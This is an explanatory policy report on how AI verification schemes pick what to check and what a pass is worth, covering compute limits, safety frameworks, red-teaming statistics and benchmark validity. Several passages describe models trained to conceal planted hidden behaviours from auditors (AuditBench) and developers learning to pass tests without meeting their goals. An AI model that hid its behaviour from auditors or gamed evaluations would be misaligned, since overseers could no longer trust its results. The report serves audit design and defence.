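# What an AI verification scheme should measure, and why the choice decides whether it is useful

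## What does an AI verification scheme check?

An AI verification scheme is a way to check a claim about an AI system, or about the company that develops it, and tell other people whether the claim is true. The claim can be narrow (this model took a certain amount of computing power to train) or broad (this company manages the risks of its models responsibly). Outside testers already do some of this work under contract with AI companies. Larger schemes are still proposals, such as state-licensed private verifiers and treaties under which rival governments would check each other's data centers.

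The demand for verification comes from people who have to act on claims they cannot check themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) name users, insurers, investors and policymakers, and point out that many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Governments have a similar problem with each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

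Someone first has to decide what the verifier will check. People mostly care that an AI system does no serious harm, but no inspector can measure that directly, so every scheme checks something else instead.

### The parts of a scheme

Accountants have a settled vocabulary for this kind of work. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes three parties: a "responsible party" that answers for the information, a "practitioner" who examines it, and the intended users of the practitioner's report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party.

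AI verification schemes have three roles. One party, usually a developer and sometimes a government, makes a claim. A verifier examines the claim. A relying party, which may be a regulator, a customer, an insurer, a rival company or a foreign government, acts on the finding.

The verifier also needs a verification target, a specific, checkable condition that stands in for the scheme's real goal. It needs evidence about that target and a pass mark, the threshold the evidence must meet. Finally, passing or failing must have consequences, or nobody has a reason to take part.

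The table below lists these parts for two proposals. Fathom promotes a plan for state-licensed private verifiers, set out in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. Baker and colleagues describe how countries might check compliance with an international agreement.

| Part | Licensed private verifiers (Fathom) | International agreement (Baker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Party making the claim | An AI company that volunteers | A government or a private institution, the "Prover" |
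| Verifier | An expert body independent of industry | A government body or a third party |
| Relying party | Customers and the public; possibly courts | The other parties to the agreement |
| Target | Technical criteria the verifier writes to match outcomes the government has set | An agreed rule on AI models, data and code |
| Evidence | Whatever the criteria call for | Confidential declarations, compared with data from chips, sensors and staff |
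| Pass mark | The verifier sets it | The rule contains it, for example a maximum number of operations |
| After a pass | A seal of approval, perhaps with protection from lawsuits | Development or deployment goes ahead |
| After a fail | No seal; a model that slips later loses its certificate | Other states decide on a response, such as sanctions |

The consequences of a pass matter when choosing what to check, because relying parties tend to assume a pass covers more than the verifier checked. Auditors call this the "expectations gap", which Brundage and colleagues define as the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job that auditors have. If a seal also shields a company from lawsuits, that misreading has legal effects.

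### Training, developers and their safety rules

Almost every scheme uses a few terms from AI development. Developers build a modern AI model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program. A scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

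Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days.

California SB 53 (2025), in AGORA's copy of the text, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is broadly a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, but definitions differ. Brundage and colleagues ignore compute and include any developer whose systems perform no more than a year behind the best, because they think capabilities bear more directly on risk. A company that matched the leaders with a tenth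 of their compute could meet this definition but not California's.

A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

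### From goal to pass

An AI verification scheme starts with a goal, the state of the world its designers want to bring about. The designers pick a target to stand in for that goal. The verifier gathers evidence about the target, compares the evidence with the pass mark, and issues a pass or a fail.

Each link can fail. A developer may hide a training run, leaving the evidence incomplete, or a tester may do sloppy work. Better checking fixes these faults, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen target.

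Suppose a government wants to prevent anyone from building dangerously capable models, so it limits training compute to 10^26 operations. A company then finds a more efficient training method and builds a dangerous model with half that amount. Inspectors who measure the compute accurately and report it honestly will find that the company complied, even though it built the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

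No later check could have caught the mistake, because nobody was responsible for comparing the limit with the danger. The inspectors compared the company's compute with the limit, and anyone who reviewed their work compared it with the inspection manual. More accurate meters would have made the certificate more convincing without making it more useful.

Much of this report is about the gap between what a verification scheme checks and the goal it is meant to verify. That gap results in false passes, which are passes given when the goal has not been achieved.

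A developer can pass verification without the goal being achieved, either because the evidence misled the verifier or because meeting the target did not serve the goal. A target's validity is how far meeting it indicates that the goal has been achieved. Baker and colleagues, whose work is almost entirely about better evidence, acknowledge this limit. They write that even a robust finding that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train does not settle whether the rule addresses the original concern, which requires a separate analysis.

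Engineers met the same problem decades ago. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defense contractor TRW, summarized it in two questions in 1984 (quoted in GlobalSpec's excerpt from *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). In verification, engineers ask "am I building the product right?", which means checking the product against its specification. In validation, they ask "am I building the right product?", which means checking whether the specification describes what the users need. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, applies the distinction to testing by asking whether you tested what you were supposed to test and whether you tested the right things.

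*Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) reports that on large projects at TRW and IBM, errors in requirements and design outnumbered errors in the code, and an error cost more to fix the later it was found. The proportions may differ for AI treaties, but late fixes would probably cost more there too, because people would have built a great deal on a faulty requirement by the time they discovered it.

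He advised making requirements testable early. "Real-time response" to a query is too vague to test, so he would instead require a response within 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third. An AI scheme likewise needs to replace "safe" with requirements that have a number or a yes-or-no answer. But a precise requirement can still be the wrong one. If an operator needs an answer in 2 seconds, a system that takes 9 seconds will still pass a 10-second requirement.

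According to the accounting body ICAEW, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A compute limit does well on reliability and understandability, but whether it is relevant is an open question.

In AI policy, "evaluation" usually means measuring what a model or company is like. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as a training compute figure. Evaluation is also different from validation in Boehm's sense, because a verifier can evaluate a model thoroughly using the wrong test.

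### Four kinds of target for one goal

A scheme can check the inputs to a model, the procedures its developer followed, properties of the model that show up in tests, or results in the world. To compare these, suppose the goal is that no model able to help make a biological weapon is public without working safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filters that block its answers. SB 53 lists expert-level help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

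#### Inputs: the developer reports its training compute

Baker and colleagues include disclosure of training compute among the rules an international agreement might contain. The verifier would check that the reported figure is accurate and that the developer has reported every large training run.

Passing a check on training compute would not show whether a model can help anyone make a weapon. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure, and the relation between the two shifts as algorithms improve. It also depends on the training data. A modest model trained on specialist biology papers may be more useful to a weapon-maker than a larger model that was not. The compute figure also contains no information about safeguards, since two copies of the same model, one with filters and one without, would have the same training compute.

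A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider may be able to confirm the number. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definition of a frontier model, it has to consider similar qualities, namely how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute makes sense as a measure for SB 53, which uses its threshold to decide which companies deserve closer attention, but compute alone would be a very weak check on biological risk.

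#### Procedures: the developer followed its safeguards policy

Here the verifier reads the policy, then checks test logs and sign-off records and interviews staff to find out whether people followed it. This is much closer to the goal than a compute figure, since the policy is at least about safeguards.

Passing a check of procedures doesn't show whether the procedures work. For example, a policy might require staff to try 200 dangerous questions on each new model and fix the model if it answers any of them. The staff could do all of this and keep excellent records, and the model might still answer one of the 200 questions when a user puts it into a fictional story. The gap between following the policy and preventing harm is wider when the developer wrote the policy, because a company can make compliance easy by promising little. The advantage of procedures is that a verifier can check them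 before any harm occurs, but whether this outweighs the fact that they don't measure results directly is disputed.

#### Tested properties: attacks on the safeguards rarely succeed

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, the verifier examines the model itself rather than the paperwork around it. Skilled testers try to get past the model's safeguards, and the target might be that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 yields usable help with a weapon.

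The percentage does not account for repeated attempts, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent, even though the model would have met the target comfortably. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice and ban someone who makes hundreds of them, so the true figure could be far lower. It could also be higher if the attacker knows a method that the testers did not try.

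A pass also doesn't show how the model will behave after the next update. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behavior can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Somebody also has to judge what counts as "usable help". Testers who are not biologists may approve an answer that an expert would find alarming, or count a useless one as usable help.

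SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't set a target like this one, with a figure that a model must stay under.

#### Results: nobody has traced an incident to the model

Checking real-world outcomes seems like the natural choice. For example, the verifier could wait for a fixed period, such as a year after the model's release, and then check whether investigators have connected the model to any attempt to make or use a biological weapon.

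A pass would not show whether the safeguards worked or nobody had seriously tested them. Biological attacks are rare, so a company could release a capable model with no safeguards and go a year without an incident because no one with the intent and the laboratory skills had tried to use it. The company would still have failed to meet the goal from the day of release. An attack might also take more than a year to prepare.

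It is also difficult to trace a weapon to a particular model, because its maker may have used several models along with textbooks, and investigators may never recover the conversations. The legal definition of an incident is also narrow. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But for biological weapons, the definition requires actual harm, so a plot that police stopped in time would not appear to qualify. The target here would count a foiled plot. Even so, a model can fail only after someone has used it in an attempt, and by then people may have been hurt.

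Combining all four targets would close some of the gaps. Adversarial testing would cover the safeguards that a compute figure misses, and incident reports might reveal an attack method that the testers had overlooked. But a developer could report its compute correctly, follow a sensible policy, keep its test figure below the threshold and have no recorded incidents, and still have safeguards that would fail against a technique no tester has thought of and no attacker has used.

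## How much does a pass tell the people who rely on it?

Every scheme will give some false passes, so a relying party has to judge how strong a pass is as evidence. A pass might raise a customer's confidence in a developer from 60 percent to 63 percent, or to 92 percent. The size of the increase depends on how often the scheme passes developers that achieve the goal and how often it passes developers that miss it.

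### Calculating what a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, combines those two rates with the confidence the relying party started with:

P(achieved | pass) = P(pass | achieved) × P(achieved) / [P(pass | achieved) × P(achieved) + P(pass | missed) × P(missed)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a developer has achieved the goal, given that it passed.

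In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 60 achieve the goal, but nobody can see which. One verifier, which reviews documents, passes 95 percent of the developers that achieve the goal (57 of them) and 85 percent of the rest (34). Only 57 of its 91 passes go to developers that achieve the goal, so a pass should raise a customer's confidence that a developer achieves it from 60 percent to about 63 percent.

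Another verifier sets a demanding test, which 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second can pass. A pass raises confidence to about 92 percent. If developers in the second group then work out what the testers look for, until half of them can pass without achieving the goal, a pass raises confidence to only about 71 percent, even though the test hasn't changed.

| Check | Passes among the 60 that achieve the goal | Passes among the 40 that miss it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
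|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 57 | 34 | 1.1 | 63% |
| Demanding test | 48 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| Same test, once half the failing developers can pass it | 48 | 20 | 1.6 | 71% |

The likelihood ratio is P(pass | achieved) divided by P(pass | missed). The term is common in medicine, and *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in someone without it. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the odds after a pass, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Confidence of 60 percent is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a ratio of 8 raises those odds to 12 to 1, or 92 percent confidence.

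Accurate checking doesn't prevent this. If all 91 developers really had the required documents, 34 of the passes would still be false. A high pass rate doesn't help either. If all 100 developers had passed, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the pass would be worthless. (Failing an easy review is more informative. Six of the nine developers that failed had missed the goal, so a fail should cut confidence to 33 percent.)

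A customer's confidence after a pass also depends on their confidence before it. If only 10 of the 100 developers achieved the goal, the demanding test would pass 8 of those and 9 of the other 90, so a pass would leave a customer slightly under 50 percent confident that the developer had achieved it.

Either rate is hard to measure in practice, because someone has to know which developers achieved the goal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, got around this problem for website seals by using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned the site's downloads for spyware. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4 percent of sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of seals, were untrustworthy by this measure, against 2.5 percent of the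 other sites in a sample of more than 500,000. If certified sites were a small share of the sample, the likelihood ratio was about 0.45, so the seal should have made visitors more wary.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor used different criteria from TRUSTe, which let a site keep its seal while sending users hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, pointing out that 12 percent of applicants never earned certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that the process was somewhat demanding, but they don't compare certified sites with uncertified ones, which is the comparison a visitor needs.

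### Five properties of a good target

Several faults can push a likelihood ratio towards 1 or make a good ratio go out of date. Considering each fault separately helps when choosing a target.

| Property | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Validity | Have developers that meet the target usually achieved the goal? |
| Detection | When a developer has fallen short, how often does the verifier notice? |
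| Cost of an empty pass | How hard is it to pass without achieving the goal? |
| Coverage | What could go wrong outside the part the verifier checks? |
| Duration | How long does a pass stay true? |

Software offers a rare chance to measure validity, because experts can judge whether a piece of code is good enough. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, in which AI models fix problems in real software and automated tests grade the fixes. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68 percent of a set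 of human fixes that the projects had adopted. The models came from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the share may be different now.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions for lacking details that were missing from the instructions, while others accept incomplete solutions. Both errors push the likelihood ratio towards 1. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation.

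A verifier that measures the right thing can still miss a fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best additional tool.

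If an auditor using that best tool never raised a false alarm, a clean result would be about 2.4 times (1/0.42) as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one. That would raise confidence that the model is sound from 60 percent to 78 percent. But the detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but gave little advantage on the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can't be sure which rate applies.

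Even if testers catch most unsafe models, a pass tells us little when they also "break" most models that are safe in practice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two invented teams of attackers. Both succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models, but one also succeeds against 10 percent of acceptable models and the other against 85 percent. The first team is 9 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1). The second is only 1.5 times as likely (0.15/0.1). Measuring a team's detection rate requires a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

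The drop from 92 to 71 percent in the example happened because failing developers found an easier way to pass than fixing their safeguards. Easy passes may also explain TRUSTe's results. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal than sites people already trusted, so if the seal was easy for both to get, the untrustworthy sites had a stronger reason to apply. Pressure to pass makes this problem worse over time, because developers keep looking for shortcuts.

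A system can pass overall while failing badly for one group of users, and deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out when this can happen. Let τ be the permitted failure rate, p₀ the rate for most users, and p_G the rate for the group. The overall rate stays under the limit whenever the group's share of use is below (τ − p₀)/(p_G − p₀). With a 5 percent limit and a 2 percent failure rate for most users, the system could fail half the time for a group making up 6 percent of use and still have an overall failure rate of 4.9 percent. Checking a group that makes up 1 percent of use takes a sample about 100 times as large as the group alone would need, unless the verifier deliberately oversamples that group.

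Coverage can also fail at a larger scale. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. A careful test of a public model doesn't cover a more capable one that staff use internally. Negotiators risk a similar mistake if they break an international agreement into subgoals that leave something out.

Confidence in a pass can fall quickly if nobody checks the model again. Suppose a developer updates its model every month, and each update has a 5 percent chance of breaking the safeguards. Confidence of 92 percent that the safeguards work would then fall to about 50 percent within a year. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. deVadoss would limit each pass to one fixed combination of model, instructions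 and tools, and give it an expiry date.

### What is easy to verify and what matters

The properties that matter most tend to be harder to measure. Inspectors can measure training compute, but they cannot directly measure whether a model would help a determined attacker, which matters far more.

For rare harms, the conflict is partly arithmetic. If a model produces a harmful answer with probability p on each test prompt, the chance that n independent prompts reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get that chance below 5 percent, the tester needs roughly 3/p prompts. Kaur gives the exact numbers:

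| True rate of harmful answers | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a perfect score to rule out a 1 percent rate of harmful answers. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59 percent of the time. Prompts built from the same template provide less evidence, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

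Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that no affordable benchmark would be big enough for very rare ones. Testing by skilled attackers is more efficient. When the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, one failed attempt by the better of the two hypothetical teams provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. But relying on experts means trusting their skill, and outsiders can't easily repeat their work, so a foreign government might prefer a weaker test that it could run itself.

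Left to themselves, people who write tests often choose what is easy to score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for known risks defined in advance. It also found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on a simple pass rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish minor harms from serious ones. Sixty-eight percent of the benchmarks test single exchanges, although a real attacker can continue the conversation.

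### Construct validity

Measurement theorists say a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or safety, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits like personality. Consistent scores don't establish construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

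The largest review of the question for AI is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in which 29 experts assessed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 conference papers. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. Pairs of experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but the shortcomings are too common for that to matter much.

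Bean and colleagues looked at how researchers design benchmarks. Another approach is to compare models' scores across benchmarks. If two tests both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same label mostly agreed, while safety tests with the same label often didn't. This could mean that the safety tests are bad, or that a word like "bias" covers several unrelated things. Either way, "a good score on a bias test" is too vague a requirement for a verification scheme, because a model that does well on one bias test may do poorly on another.

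BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise its model's BBQ score by improving the model's reasoning, without making it less biased.

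*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests that HELM Safety, a public ranking of models, uses to test whether models refuse. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent. As with the document review, a pass on these three sets is now so common that it barely separates one model from another.

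The fourth, HarmBench, still distinguished between the 81 models, but its score mixed several abilities. The researchers' predictions of which questions a model would pass were much more accurate when they assumed separate abilities for direct requests, requests hidden in longer passages, and requests for copyrighted text than when they assumed one general tendency to refuse. This matters for the biological weapons example because only 56 of the 398 HarmBench questions they analyzed concern chemical or biological harm. A model that complied with all 56 and refused everything else would score 86 percent, well above the average of 67.

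### When a weak pass helps and when it does harm

Defenders of weak checks can reply that a check can change a company as well as inform outsiders. To pass even a document review, a company has to write down who is responsible for what, keep records and hold meetings about safety, and some of these practices may last. TRUSTe made this kind of argument when it pointed out that every site had to change something before certification.

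Workplace safety offers good evidence that passing a check of procedures can be informative. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard that requires companies to have certain safety procedures but sets no limit on injuries. It combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury data and compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries, and certification then reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20 percent. This is evidence against dismissing such checks as paperwork. The result may not carry over to rare AI disasters, though, because a factory has enough minor injuries to learn which of its procedures work.

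A weak pass can do harm if it leads customers to take fewer precautions. In the document review example, suppose that each of the 40 developers that miss the goal causes 10 incidents a year, or 400 in total. Suppose too that the review improves their habits as much as OHSAS 18001 did, cutting incidents by 20 percent to 320. If customers carry on as before, the review has done some good. But 34 of those developers now hold a certificate, and their customers may drop precautions such as filtering the model's answers or testing it before use. If that raises incidents at the 34 developers by more than about 29 percent, the total will exceed the 400 that would have occurred without the review.

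A rise from 60 to 63 percent wouldn't reassure a rational customer, but real customers don't see those numbers. A worthless seal can keep its reputation for years, Edelman suggests, because some people judge it by the companies that held it early on and others never find out that it means little. A weak pass can also stop someone from looking further. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its own privacy policy.

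A weak pass is most likely to do harm when the people who rely on it have useful precautions they might drop, or when it replaces a stronger check or protects the developer from lawsuits. If the main benefit is better habits, a regulator could require the records and the meetings without issuing a public certificate.

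## Should a scheme check procedures or results?

A verifier can check whether a developer took certain steps, or it can check the results of those steps. Document review was the weakest check in the earlier example, but some procedures are worth checking, and some results take too long to appear. Regulators of food, medicine and factories have faced this choice for decades, and researchers have measured how often following a procedure leads to the intended result.

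### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A technology-based rule requires specific equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, and usually to carry out the plan.

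| Kind of rule | Food example | AI example | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes steps | Cook the meat to a set temperature | Run a named set of tests before release | Companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Sets a result | Keep *Salmonella* below a set share of samples | Keep successful attacks below 1 in 100 | Government can measure the result cheaply |
| Requires planning | Find and control the points where contamination could enter | Write a safety framework and comply with it | Neither condition holds, but government can tell a serious plan from an empty one |

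A performance-based rule doesn't always require measuring harm directly. A regulator can work out a power plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, because a given amount of each fuel releases a fixed amount of carbon dioxide. A regulator can't work out an AI model's danger from its training compute in the same way, because the two have no fixed relation.

AI fits the conditions for management-based rules fairly well. The worst results are rare and hard to trace, and methods change too quickly for a detailed list of steps to stay useful. California's SB 53 largely takes this approach, requiring large developers to write and follow a safety framework. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that the conditions that rule out the other two approaches may also make it hard for government to judge what good management is. If nobody knows which precautions prevent a disaster, an inspector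 will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

Regulators can also combine the three. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to plan for contamination, and it also tests their products for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. It doesn't rely on the tests alone, because they cover few samples and some meat has to ship before the laboratory results arrive.

### Getting a company to look for its own risks

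A company that has to plan for its own risks may not want to find them. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions, first whether to pay C for planning and then whether to carry out the plan. Planning reveals M, the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. Without penalties, the company plans only if the expected value of M is greater than C, and carries out the plan only if M is positive.

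| Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What government has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

They think the last row is probably the most common. In the third row, a company that expects the government to enforce whatever plan it writes may prefer not to write one. Suppose planning has a 10 percent chance of saving a company $1 million, for an expected gain of $100,000. If planning also has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a measure that helps only the public, costs the company $2 million and becomes compulsory once found, the company can expect to lose $100,000 overall and is better off not planning.

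An AI developer could face the same incentive on a larger scale. Say a study of whether a model can help with biological weapons costs $2 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding a danger that would cost $50 million to fix. If the developer has to fix whatever it finds, the study's expected cost is $12 million. A purely self-interested developer would do the study only if the expected penalty for skipping it were higher than that. If inspectors caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $120 million. Lawsuits, reputation and the consciences of its staff also affect the developer's decision, but a scheme that verifies only whether developers fix known dangers gives them a reason not to look for more.

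Food safety shows how this kind of rule works. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food company lists what could contaminate its products and identifies the steps where it can control each hazard. It sets a limit for each step, monitors the step, and records what it does when something goes wrong. American meat and poultry plants began using the system in the late 1990s.

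Compliance was poor at first. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1 percent of the total, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. A different agency inspected fish processors once a year. About half the time, the product line the inspector had come to see wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

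Even so, *Salmonella* became 10 to 60 percent less common in meat, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. Massachusetts credited a similar planning law with helping to cut toxic emissions by 87 percent, but many nearby states without such a law also did better than the national average.

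If the planning rule did cause some of the improvement in the food industry, it did so even though almost every plant in the sample would have failed a strict check. A rule can change a whole industry even if customers learn little about any one company from the fact that it passed.

### Two ways for a policy to fail

A company may write a policy and ignore it, or follow the policy faithfully and achieve nothing. Sociologists call both "decoupling". Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe the first as a gap between policy and practice and the second as a gap between means and ends. Researchers had mostly studied the first, but Bromley and Powell argue that the gap between means and ends has become more common and matters more.

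A developer's policy might require two experts to read every test result before a model is released. If the experts sign the form without reading the results, the developer isn't following its policy, and a verifier can discover this through interviews, access logs or a surprise visit. But if the experts read every result and the tests can't detect the danger, more visits will only confirm that the experts are following the policy, and someone has to examine the tests to find the fault.

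Bromley and Powell expect the gap between means and ends to grow where outsiders demand accountability and it is hard to see whether the activity works. In response, organizations add internal structures, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main goals. This is a danger for AI verification because a safety team that spends its limited hours documenting a useless test has less time to design a better one.

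### Rare disasters can't be counted in time

The best argument for checking procedures is that the worst results may never happen often enough to provide sufficient data. The earlier estimate that a tester needs roughly 3/p clean prompts applies the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If n independent trials of any kind produce no failures, then with 95 percent confidence the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

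The 3 comes from a logarithm. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials.

A tester can send a model 30,000 prompts in an afternoon, but nobody can release 30,000 models and wait to see whether any contributes to a catastrophe. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, so 30,000 releases would take about 9,000 years.

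A shorter clean record is only weak evidence of safety. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3 percent per release. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 20 releases would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the record alone. Past releases are also a poor guide to future ones, because the new models are more capable.

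It would be just as hard to show from disasters alone that a verification scheme works. Suppose 1 release in 100 leads to a serious disaster and verification halves the rate. A study with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,700 verified releases and as many unverified ones.

Drug regulators have an easier task than AI regulators. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether AI could have an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. They point out that drug regulators usually know what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure it. Drug trials can also be large enough for ordinary statistics to apply. Regulators of frontier AI may not know which harms to look for or how to assign probabilities to them, and even defining the product is difficult.

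Procedures can also be checked earlier than results and tend to change more slowly. Gomez and colleagues compare possible subjects for internal audits and rate model tests as the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but also the fastest to go out of date. Findings about governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, last longer but are less direct.

A scheme therefore can't wait for disasters to show whether its procedures work, because that evidence would come too late. It needs evidence from other sources, since nothing above shows that the procedures are effective.

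### When the result leaves no trace

Sometimes the finished model doesn't contain the evidence a verifier needs, so waiting wouldn't help. The clearest case is machine unlearning, where a developer has to remove the influence of certain data from a model, perhaps because a person has withdrawn consent or because the data describes how to make a weapon. The developer can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or adjust the existing model to approximate the result of retraining.

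Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that comparing the adjusted model with one that never saw the data can't prove removal. In each small step of training, the training program changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce its errors on a batch of examples. Two different batches can lead to almost the same change.

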